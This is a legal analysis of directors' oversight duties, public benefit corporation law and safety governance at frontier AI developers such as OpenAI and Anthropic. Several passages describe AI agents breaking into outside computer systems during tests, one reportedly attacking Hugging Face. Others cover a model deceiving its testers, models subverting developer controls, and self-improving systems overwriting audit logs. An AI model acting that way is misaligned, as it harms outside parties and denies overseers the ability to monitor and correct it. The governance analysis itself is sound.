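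In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Boeing's lawyers Nelles, Traps and colleagues advise boards to give committees clear mandates and to keep records of how they follow up on problems. A frontier developer could easily do both. If its safety staff reported some dangerous behavior in every new model and listed countermeasures each time, a judge would probably see the yellow flags that Zurn saw at Boeing.

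### Bad bets and broken laws

Delaware courts treat a failure to monitor business risk very differently from a failure to monitor compliance with binding statutes and regulations. In 2009, a judge ruled on a suit by Citigroup's stockholders against the bank's directors over its losses on subprime mortgages. He refused to hold the directors liable for misjudging a business risk, because he would have had to decide in hindsight whether they had made the right bet. In a later case, another Delaware judge called business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks "black and white."

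The SolarWinds case is closer to AI. Hackers corrupted the company's software updates and used them to get into the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Stockholders sued, saying the board had failed to oversee cybersecurity. The judge dismissed the suit in 2022, reasoning that unless a law requires otherwise, how much a company spends to protect itself from other people's crimes is a business decision. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal the next year.

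SolarWinds is an awkward precedent for holding an AI company's directors responsible for misuse. If criminals steal a model or trick it into helping them attack a hospital, the directors will argue that they too faced a risk of crime by outsiders. The SolarWinds judge wrote that he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which failing to monitor business risk led to liability. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that AI might provide one, given how large the harm could be. That probably misreads the judge, because he was imagining extreme bad faith by directors, and a catastrophe can follow from an honest mistake.

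Directors have no such freedom if the company is breaking the law, even if they think a violation is worth the fine. In *Massey* (2011), stockholders of a coal company sued after an explosion killed 29 miners. They alleged that the chief executive dominated the board, knowingly broke mine safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. The judge found it reasonably conceivable that the company's leaders had, in bad faith, made lawbreaking part of how they ran the business.

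Suppose a statute required the hypothetical Larkspur AI to test each model for a month before release, skipping the test would add $50 million in revenue, and the maximum fine were $1 million. A board that voted to skip the test would breach its duty of loyalty, even after honest and informed discussion, and the exculpation clause would not cover the breach. Without the statute, the business judgment rule would protect the same vote.

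*Massey* is hard to use without proof that directors knew about the illegality. The plaintiffs in the second Boeing case relied on it, arguing that the board had approved production schedules that no one could meet safely. Zurn rejected the comparison because the schedules broke no law, and Boeing had delayed them when defects appeared. The Massey stockholders never won a judgment either. A judge dismissed their claims against the company's former directors and officers in 2017, according to a notice on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page.

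### If Larkspur's agents break into another company

The first issue in a suit against Larkspur's directors would be whether the safety of its models is mission-critical. Under the test in Thompson Coburn's *Why ‘Mission-Critical’ Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors* (2026), a risk is mission-critical if the company can't operate lawfully without actively monitoring it. Larkspur sells only AI models, so it looks a lot like Blue Bell. A conglomerate could argue that AI is only one of its businesses, but Stanford Law School argues that a flaw in an AI system that runs every product would spread to all of them.

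Larkspur's directors have a better argument in the lack of AI regulation. Food, drugs and aircraft each had a federal regulator and extensive rules long before these stockholders sued. Stanford Law School concedes that Delaware courts have not automatically treated software risks as mission-critical. The lack of regulation might not matter much to a judge if Larkspur's board had never discussed safety, but it could matter in a closer case.

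Larkspur could avoid most of the risk of a claim like the one in the Blue Bell case by putting safety on the agenda of every board meeting and having its safety staff report quarterly. Plaintiffs would then need to point to a red flag. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems. Whether such a break-in counts as a red flag depends largely on what the directors learn about it, and they would be liable or not based on how they respond.

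Suppose one of Larkspur's agents gets into another company's servers during a test. The engineers shut it down and tell the head of safety, who tells nobody. The directors have not ignored a red flag, because they never saw one. But having no channel for hearing about such incidents would count against them. The head of safety might also be liable under the McDonald's decision.

Now suppose he does tell the directors. They question him, he closes the gap the agent used, and two months later another agent gets out by a different route. The directors would almost certainly win, because Zurn's second ruling protects directors who respond honestly, even if their response fails.

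The directors would face a serious risk of liability after a second break-in through the same gap. Suppose they learned from the first report that the gap was still open and that closing it would mean suspending tests for a month, but they moved on to the next item without asking a question. An agent then used the gap to get into a hospital network, and Larkspur paid $300 million to settle the hospital's claims. The first break-in would resemble the first 737 MAX crash, because the directors knew about it, it foreshadowed the later harm, and the minutes show no response. If the minutes instead showed that the directors debated for an hour and decided to add monitoring while the tests continued, the suit would probably fail, even if the monitoring turned out to be too weak.

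A report that a model had deceived its testers in a simulation would be weaker evidence, because nobody outside the company would have been harmed and the safety staff might find similar behavior in most models.

Whether the break-ins are illegal also matters. Federal computer-crime law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and Larkspur could say that it never intended its agent to do that. That excuse becomes less convincing each time the company reruns the test with the same kind of agent after learning that a break-in can happen.

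### What the state laws add

State laws on frontier AI could give plaintiffs clearer violations to cite. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Stanford Law School. Their developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around their internal controls. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

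Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". These include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The statute excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so the behavior in Larkspur's simulation would probably not qualify, but the same behavior during ordinary work might.

SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This may be its most important effect on directors, because it makes breaking a company's own promise a violation of law. If Larkspur promises in its framework to suspend any agent that escapes its controls, directors who knowingly let such an agent keep running are in a position close to that of the directors in *Massey*. But the company writes the framework, so its lawyers can keep the promises vague.

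A missed report by itself would rarely support a suit for damages. Stanford Law School advises plaintiffs to treat a violation of SB 53 as one fact among several, because it does not automatically show bad faith. Plaintiffs would also have to show that the missed report led to the company's loss, and the Boeing plaintiffs could not show that link for the debris.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there can be no violation of it for Larkspur's board to ignore before then. Once the act applies, directors will have a duty to oversee compliance with its safety and reporting requirements, whether or not it mentions boards. The same will be true of Illinois's SB 315 for any developer it binds.

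### Whose losses count

In her first Boeing opinion, Zurn wrote that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but that corporate law recognizes "another set of victims", Boeing and its stockholders. The $237.5 million settlement therefore went to Boeing. The families received money in other ways, including $444.5 million that Boeing promised in a 2025 agreement with the Justice Department.

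The duty of oversight gives directors the least financial reason to prevent the AI disasters that worry people most. An oversight suit recovers the company's losses, so it works best when someone else has already made the company pay. If a Larkspur model helped to start an epidemic and nobody could prove it, Larkspur would lose little and its directors would have little to repay. If the victims could prove it, their claims might be many times what Larkspur could pay, and any money from the directors or their insurers would make little difference.

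Yehonatan Shiman thinks directors' oversight duty has grown too large. His September 2026 article on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, opens with the Meta trial of July 2025, which ended in a $190 million settlement. Scott+Scott, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Study* that Meta also reformed its standards for director independence and its insider trading policies.

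But that was one trial in 29 years, and insurers are paying the settlement. Zurn dismissed the second Boeing case less than three weeks before Shiman's article appeared. Directors have little reason to fear a judgment, so if the duty has become a burden, it is mainly because of the cost of fighting these suits and the paperwork that boards produce to prevent them.

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that the existing oversight duty is adequate for AI. He writes mostly about companies that use AI to watch for fraud and other violations. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never raised, so a missed violation does not by itself show bad faith. Directors may also rely on experts, but not blindly. Evidence that the software is failing, such as an unexplained drop in alerts or whistleblower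 reports of problems it missed, is itself a warning.

Matera thinks AI changes how directors prove their good faith but not the legal standard. That seems right as a prediction of what Delaware judges will do, but it will not reassure someone who thinks the standard was already too low. A frontier developer that uses one model to monitor another would particularly need the second kind of warning, since both models might share a blind spot.

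Stanford Law School makes a more aggressive argument about companies that automate AI research. The systems it considers can make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at doing so with each round, and work with little human approval. Such a system might overwrite the records that engineers need to reconstruct what it did, leaving managers with nothing to audit or report to the board. Logs and human approval cost money, so a company that lacks them has usually chosen to leave them out. Stanford Law School argues that this choice makes bad faith easier to prove than if the company had left them out by mistake.

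The weak point in this argument is whether the directors made the choice themselves. An engineering manager may deliberately turn off logging to save money without the directors ever hearing of it. Stanford Law School accepts this, and says the case would be strongest if directors were told that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and went ahead without adequate controls. It urges the company's general counsel to present the issue to the board as a matter of safety and legal compliance rather than business risk.

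That advice is good for the public, but a general counsel might hesitate to follow it, because his memo would be the plaintiffs' best evidence if the board ignored it. Keeping quiet is also risky, because a board with no memo, reports or discussion in its minutes would look like Blue Bell's, and the general counsel could be sued himself under the McDonald's decision.

No court appears to have decided an oversight claim about the safety of a frontier model. Stanford Law School reported after December 2025 that nobody had yet brought such a claim over self-improving AI. The first plaintiffs will have to rely mostly on cases about food, drugs and aircraft, and the directors will cite SolarWinds in their defense.

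## Does public benefit status change the duty?

Public benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit more openly, and it matters most when the company is for sale. But it gives the public no way to require them to. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware has offered the form since 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to.

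Directors of a PBC still have the duty of oversight. Section 361 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter applies general corporation law to PBCs except where the PBC rules differ, and those rules don't mention oversight. If a company's charter names safe AI as its public benefit, plaintiffs might find it easier to argue that safety is mission-critical, but they would still have to show bad faith.

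### Three interests and no weights

The charter of a Delaware public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. Safer AI would qualify, but so would benefits unrelated to safety, such as support for the arts. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter, but it does not specify how much weight each should get.

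If the hypothetical Larkspur AI had been a PBC when its directors considered a three-month delay, at a cost of $600 million, to fix a model that gave instructions for attacking power grids, they could have written in the minutes that the delay would never benefit stockholders. That statement would have put them in legal trouble at an ordinary corporation. Under section 365(b), a PBC director satisfies his fiduciary duties if his balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, say this works as a statutory business judgment rule.

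The same rule would probably protect Larkspur's directors if they released the model at once. Their staff estimated that an immediate release would cause an expected $5 billion in harm and earn $600 million in profit. A stockholder could argue that no sensible person would approve that trade, and this is the closest the statute comes to forbidding a release. But the directors could reply that the estimate was rough, or that a competitor was about to release something similar, and a judge would be reluctant to call them irrational.

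Even directors who do no balancing at all face little financial risk. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance is neither bad faith nor disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Such a clause can therefore protect directors who never considered the public. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, so the law normally treats a director with $50 million of Larkspur stock as disinterested when he weighs stockholders' returns against the safety of a power grid.

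The words "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides" let a company hold its directors to a stricter standard. A frontier developer could write into its charter that failing to balance is a breach of loyalty, but this would expose its directors to damages, and few would be eager to serve on those terms.

### Who can sue

Patients of a hospital that Larkspur's model helped shut down could not sue Larkspur's directors for failing to balance competing interests. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. The patients might still sue Larkspur itself for their injuries, as they could if it were an ordinary corporation.

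Only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

This makes a large difference at Anthropic, which was preparing in the fall of 2026 to list its shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports estimates of its value as high as $2 trillion. At that value, a 2% stake would cost $40 billion, but after a listing a $2 million stake is enough. That is one millionth of the company, and a small charity concerned about AI safety could afford it.

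Such a charity could invoke a duty that James McRitchie could not when he sued Meta's directors over harm to the wider economy, because a PBC's directors must weigh harm to outsiders. Its case would still be hard to win, because it would have to meet the usual requirements for a derivative suit and then overcome the protection in section 365(b). Damages would go to Anthropic, which might have lost nothing if the release was profitable. The charity would want a court order stopping the release instead, but it would probably hear about the decision too late to get one.

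Under Section 366, stockholders must also receive a report at least every two years on the PBC's objectives, how it measures progress and how well it has done. The PBC need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

### When a PBC is for sale

In July 2026, Delaware judge Nathan Cook held for the first time that the Revlon rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). The rule requires a board to seek the best price in a cash sale. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

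MPower was running short of the $17 million in cash that its debt agreements required, according to Cooley (2026), a law firm. Two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of the stock, offered new financing and asked for the right to convert their existing debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 per share in 2021. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors searched for alternatives and approved the deal, and other stockholders sued because they thought the search had been too limited.

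Cook reasoned that directors cannot balance three interests while pursuing price alone, and he dismissed the suit under section 365(b). The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were disinterested, and they challenged only the committee's search for a better price. They never alleged that the committee had failed to inform itself about the company's public benefit or the people its decision would affect. As Cooley points out, the directors won because nobody accused them of failing to balance the three interests, and the record did not have to show that they had balanced them.

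If Larkspur were a PBC, its directors could accept $30 billion from the buyer who promised to keep the safety staff and refuse $36 billion from the buyer who planned to dismiss them. But they could also take the $36 billion, provided they had informed themselves about how the sale would affect the public. Neither the safety staff nor anyone the model later hurt would have a claim against the directors.

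The directors' freedom to take the lower offer also has limits. Cook is a trial judge, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with him. He left open whether a court might apply "PBC enhanced scrutiny" in a future sale, which would mean asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. Stockholders also ordinarily have to approve a merger, and Larkspur's might not want to give up $6 billion.

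Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, thinks the decision confirms substantial protection for the directors of mission-driven companies, but warns that PBC status is "not a free pass." That view seems right for the sale of a company. PBC status removes a legal obstacle there, when a cautious company is most likely to lose its safety policies.

In day-to-day business the change is smaller, because directors of an ordinary corporation can usually connect a delay to the company's long-run value. Directors of a PBC don't have to make that connection. This helps most with the largest possible disasters, where the business case for caution is weakest. A PBC board can also record what it really thinks in its minutes, which may be a larger benefit than it seems.

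### How a company leaves the form

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation, and doing so is easier than it used to be. Delaware's original PBC statute required a two-thirds stockholder vote for the change, but the legislature removed the supermajority requirement in 2020, according to Cooley. The change now generally takes an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve, with no vote for the other people whose interests the directors were supposed to weigh.

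Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, appears to have dropped its benefit corporation status without telling the public. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation in March 2023 and had given up the status by May 9, 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission. Delaware's PBC statute never applied to xAI, a Nevada company, but the episode shows that a public commitment of this kind may do little to bind a private company whose owners no longer want it.

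### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI cannot leave so easily, because a nonprofit controls it and two state attorneys general supervise the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, the campaign group Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former OpenAI employee, objected to a revised plan. The group argued that a PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the charitable mission unless the charter changed the default rules.

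The attorneys general obtained such a change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a provision in the new company's charter that requires directors to "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" and says they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made the same commitment a condition of not objecting to the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

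OpenAI's directors cannot consider stockholders' losses at all when making safety decisions, a restriction that goes well beyond ordinary PBC status. Larkspur's directors could balance $600 million in lost profit against the danger to power grids and give either one more weight.

They may still be able to count the money as serving the mission, though. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that OpenAI needs the $600 million to pursue that mission, or that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner. The craigslist directors got into trouble because they did not connect their public-spirited policy to profit. An OpenAI director who wants to release a profitable model would instead have to connect the release to the mission, which should be fairly easy.

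The mission's wording doesn't rule this out. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form. This probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms. OpenAI also agreed to publish its older Charter, a statement of principles that includes long-term safety. Still, a rule requiring directors to put safety first would have been clearer than one requiring them to consider only the mission.

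#### Does the clause fit the statute?

The clause is hard to reconcile with the text of the PBC statute. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, while the clause forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests on some questions. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter vary the board's powers. But section 361 gives the PBC rules priority where they differ from the rest of corporation law. Section 365(a) also has no exception for charters that provide otherwise, although section 365(c) has one.

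OpenAI could answer that it did its balancing when it adopted the charter, so it need not give every interest some weight in every decision. Under the charter, stockholders' financial interests count in pricing, hiring and most other business, but the mission prevails on safety. Investors who bought shares under that charter also knew the terms. This is probably the better reading, since it lets the company keep a promise that two attorneys general asked for, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

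The *Drakes Landing* decision adds a practical difficulty. Cooley advises PBC boards to keep records showing that they informed themselves about all three interests and weighed them. If an OpenAI director followed the clause strictly, the record would show that he gave no weight to one of them. A careful lawyer might let him read the estimate of lost revenue and have the minutes state that he set it aside.

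If the question ever reached a court, it would most likely be through a stockholder's suit over an expensive delay. The directors could argue that they had obeyed the charter, acted on good information and had nothing personal to gain. They would probably win under section 365(b) even if the judge had doubts about the clause.

#### Who decides what counts as safety?

Under the memorandum, "safety and security issues" include everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee does in that role, along with the company board's decisions on the same matters. The memorandum does not define the term, so the directors themselves have to decide whether the clause applies in other cases.

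The clause plainly covers a decision to release a model that can help build weapons. It is less clear whether it covers a decision to give safety research 5% of the company's computing power instead of 10%, or to sign a military contract. If the directors call these budget or sales questions, they may weigh stockholders' returns in the ordinary way. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. Its later review (2026) notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

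#### Who can enforce it?

As with the balancing requirement, the public has no right to enforce the clause. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is much better placed to do so. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Fortune puts the foundation's stake at 26%, far above the 2% threshold for suing. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to discipline themselves.

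Among the other stockholders, Microsoft owns 27% of the company but has little incentive to sue to enforce the clause, because the suit would ask a judge to disregard Microsoft's own financial interest. Smaller investors who cared about the mission would face the 2% ownership threshold for suing. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which would make 2% of the company worth roughly $15 billion. These investors could argue that the threshold does not apply, because section 367 covers suits to enforce balancing and the clause forbids balancing, but that argument is untested.

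That leaves the attorneys general as possible enforcers. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit under state law, and her office describes them as "all of humanity." California's attorney general can take disputes under the memorandum to a San Francisco court. These powers are the closest the public has to a right of enforcement, and nothing similar exists for an ordinary PBC.

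Enforcement by the attorneys general is still indirect, because the nonprofit signed the memorandum and the company's individual directors did not. *Not For Private Gain* expects the attorneys general to act mainly through the nonprofit, for instance if its directors fail to remove company directors who undermine the mission. The attorneys general would need to learn about a bad decision and then be willing to take one of the most valuable companies in the country to court.

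The clause itself is fairly secure. It is in Article III of the company's charter, which the company cannot amend without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission. The memorandum can end only if both sides consent in writing, so a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from it.

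Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause. Its main evidence is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not have to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed testing on July 7. These facts suggest that OpenAI handled safety badly, but they don't show that any director weighed stockholders' returns, or even that the directors knew about the problem in time. It is difficult for anyone outside the boardroom to check whether directors follow a rule about what they may consider.

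### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on October 26, 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The prospectus describes a "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit, and the Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term. The company also says it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company," as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports.

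The prospectus also warns investors that safety measures may cost them money and still fail. Some of a model's abilities may become apparent only after release, and Anthropic says it might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense." It also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose or that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed.

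Unlike OpenAI's clause, these warnings leave Anthropic's directors free to consider returns and balance them against other interests. The warnings mainly protect the company and its directors if the directors choose caution, because investors who read them can hardly claim that they expected an ordinary business. The judge in the craigslist case held the founders to the expectations that came with a for-profit corporation, but Anthropic's investors will have bought into a PBC that told them beforehand about its other purpose.

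It is less clear how much profit Anthropic would give up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its AI research. A director who believed that claim could decide, after careful and honest balancing, that even a PBC devoted to humanity's benefit had to keep up with its competitors.

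The Los Angeles Times reports that public shareholders will have no voice in how Anthropic is run. That removes one source of pressure on the board to put returns first. It also makes a stockholder's suit, despite its obstacles, almost the only formal way for outside investors to object if the directors neglect the purpose they advertised.

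## What safety bodies do AI companies have now?

OpenAI has a committee with explicit power to halt a model's release, and Anthropic has an outside trust that elects most of its board. Google, Meta and xAI appear to have nothing comparable. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust has ever stopped or delayed a release.

How useful a safety body is depends on who chooses its members, whether they would lose money by saying no, what the company tells them, what they can stop, and who can abolish the body. OpenAI's committee has more power to stop a release than Anthropic's trustees do, but the trustees have less financial reason to want a release.

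### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so the foundation's board would ordinarily choose its members. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The committee can therefore act when it thinks the thresholds are too loose, which it could not do if it only checked whether staff had followed the rules.

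Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. For ordinary releases, chief executive Sam Altman or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee intervenes.

The committee therefore needs to hear about problems early. Suppose the advisory group recommends another month of testing and Altman decides that a week is enough. The committee would have to learn about the disagreement, understand it and vote to intervene within that week. If the committee found out after the release, it might still get the model withdrawn, but people would already have used it.

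Models can also do harm before their release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee might, however, have ordered changes to the testing if it had heard about the early signs of trouble.

Some of the committee's members are more independent of the company than others. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote. Kolter can warn about a model, but if halting it requires a majority vote, he may need the support of colleagues who also helped approve the company's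 business plans.

Even a director who served only the foundation would have a financial reason to hesitate to halt a release. If a halt cut the company's value by 2%, the foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion would lose about $4 billion that it could have spent on charity. Protecting charitable funds is a more respectable motive than personal profit, but it also gives the director a reason to favor release.

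According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI can't remove the committee's powers without California's consent, though it might seek to modify the agreement. Filling the committee with people who rarely object would be simpler and much less visible.

### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors already had great formal power in November 2023. They had no duty to increase investors' profits, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and they could dismiss Altman without anyone's permission. They dismissed him on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

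Altman's firing threatened OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion. Microsoft, the company's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back within five days of firing him.

Microsoft and the employees had no vote on the board's decision, but they won because they could take away most of what the directors controlled. The staff could have built the same models at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no say, leaving the directors with little more than a name and some contracts to govern. A director who cared only about safety might have given in for that reason.

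The episode is weaker evidence about safety vetoes than it looks, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust prompted the firing, rather than concerns about AI safety. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute the details. Employees might have been slower to defend Altman if the board had shown them that he was about to release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

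The dispute still has some bearing on safety, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for honest reports. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune. Directors who believe their chief executive has misled them have little reason to trust what he says about a model's dangers.

The committee's power to halt a release may be easier to use than the power to fire someone. Employees who would quit if a popular chief executive were fired might tolerate a two-month delay. But investors would again have a lot of money at stake, and a long halt could drive researchers to competitors.

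### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

After Altman's return, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that he told them it could not. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that chooses directors and lets them run the company.

The trust owns one Class T share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The share carries no economic rights. But it generally gives the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale.

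The trust is supposed to have five members with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that its board chose the original five after a year-long search. Anthropic later said that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with the company. So trustees need their colleagues' support every year to stay, but not management's permission. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

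The trust's membership has changed a great deal. The original trustees included Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation. In August 2026 Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, counted only three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less expertise in the danger of people losing control of AI. In October the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

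Trustees can ask experts for advice, and a good judge of people may choose directors well without understanding how a model deceives its testers. But trustees also have to recognize when the company's reassurances are wrong. To thezvi, the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

Under the trust's original design, Anthropic must notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's outside lawyers, describes this as advance notice. A merger would plausibly require notice, but releasing a new model might not.

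Reports differ on what the trust can stop. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can block company decisions. The prospectus describes a narrower power, because Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Bilanz may mean that the trust can block decisions through the directors it elects.

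Even the board's role in a release is uncertain. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier told him he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

Suppose safety staff at an AI company discover on Monday that a model due out on Friday gives usable instructions for attacking power grids, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the committee could order a halt as soon as it learned of the problem. Under Anthropic's, the trustees would have to find out about the problem and persuade the directors they chose to outvote the others. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but would need to find willing successors and get them to a board meeting before Friday.

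The trust is better suited to slower problems, such as a chief executive who has neglected safety for a year. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trust to concentrate on long-range issues and stay out of day-to-day decisions. The threat of removal may also make directors more careful, even if the trustees never remove anyone. This works only if the trustees pay attention and the directors believe the trustees would act.

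### Who picks Anthropic's board

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026 it announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors a majority. Jay Kreps, another director appointed by the trust, stepped down on May 22.

His seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, so for more than four months the trust had the right to elect a majority but did not have one. If the two groups had split, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie.

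Outsiders could not easily tell which directors the trust had chosen. Kingston thought Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, towards the majority it announced in April. According to loops, common stockholders elected her, and the trust elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

#### The seventh director

Reports also differ on the seventh seat. Before the share sale, investors who held preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Under the prospectus, the trust elects a majority of the board, at least four of the seven directors, and the stockholders as a whole elect the rest. Investors therefore no longer appear to have their own seat.

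The founders control the vote for those remaining seats. A company they set up, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the voting power on general stockholder matters. Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how it votes the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore outvote all public investors combined. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the Class A shares available to the public carry one vote each.

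The trust's fourth board seat is less secure than its other three. The prospectus gives the trust authority to elect its directors "generally," which leaves room for exceptions, and thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. If the trust needed someone else's agreement to fill that seat, it would fully control only three seats, one short of a majority.

#### Who can overrule the trust

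In the 2023 design, large supermajorities of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. Before the share sale, according to loops, the company's charter had no provision for stockholders to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

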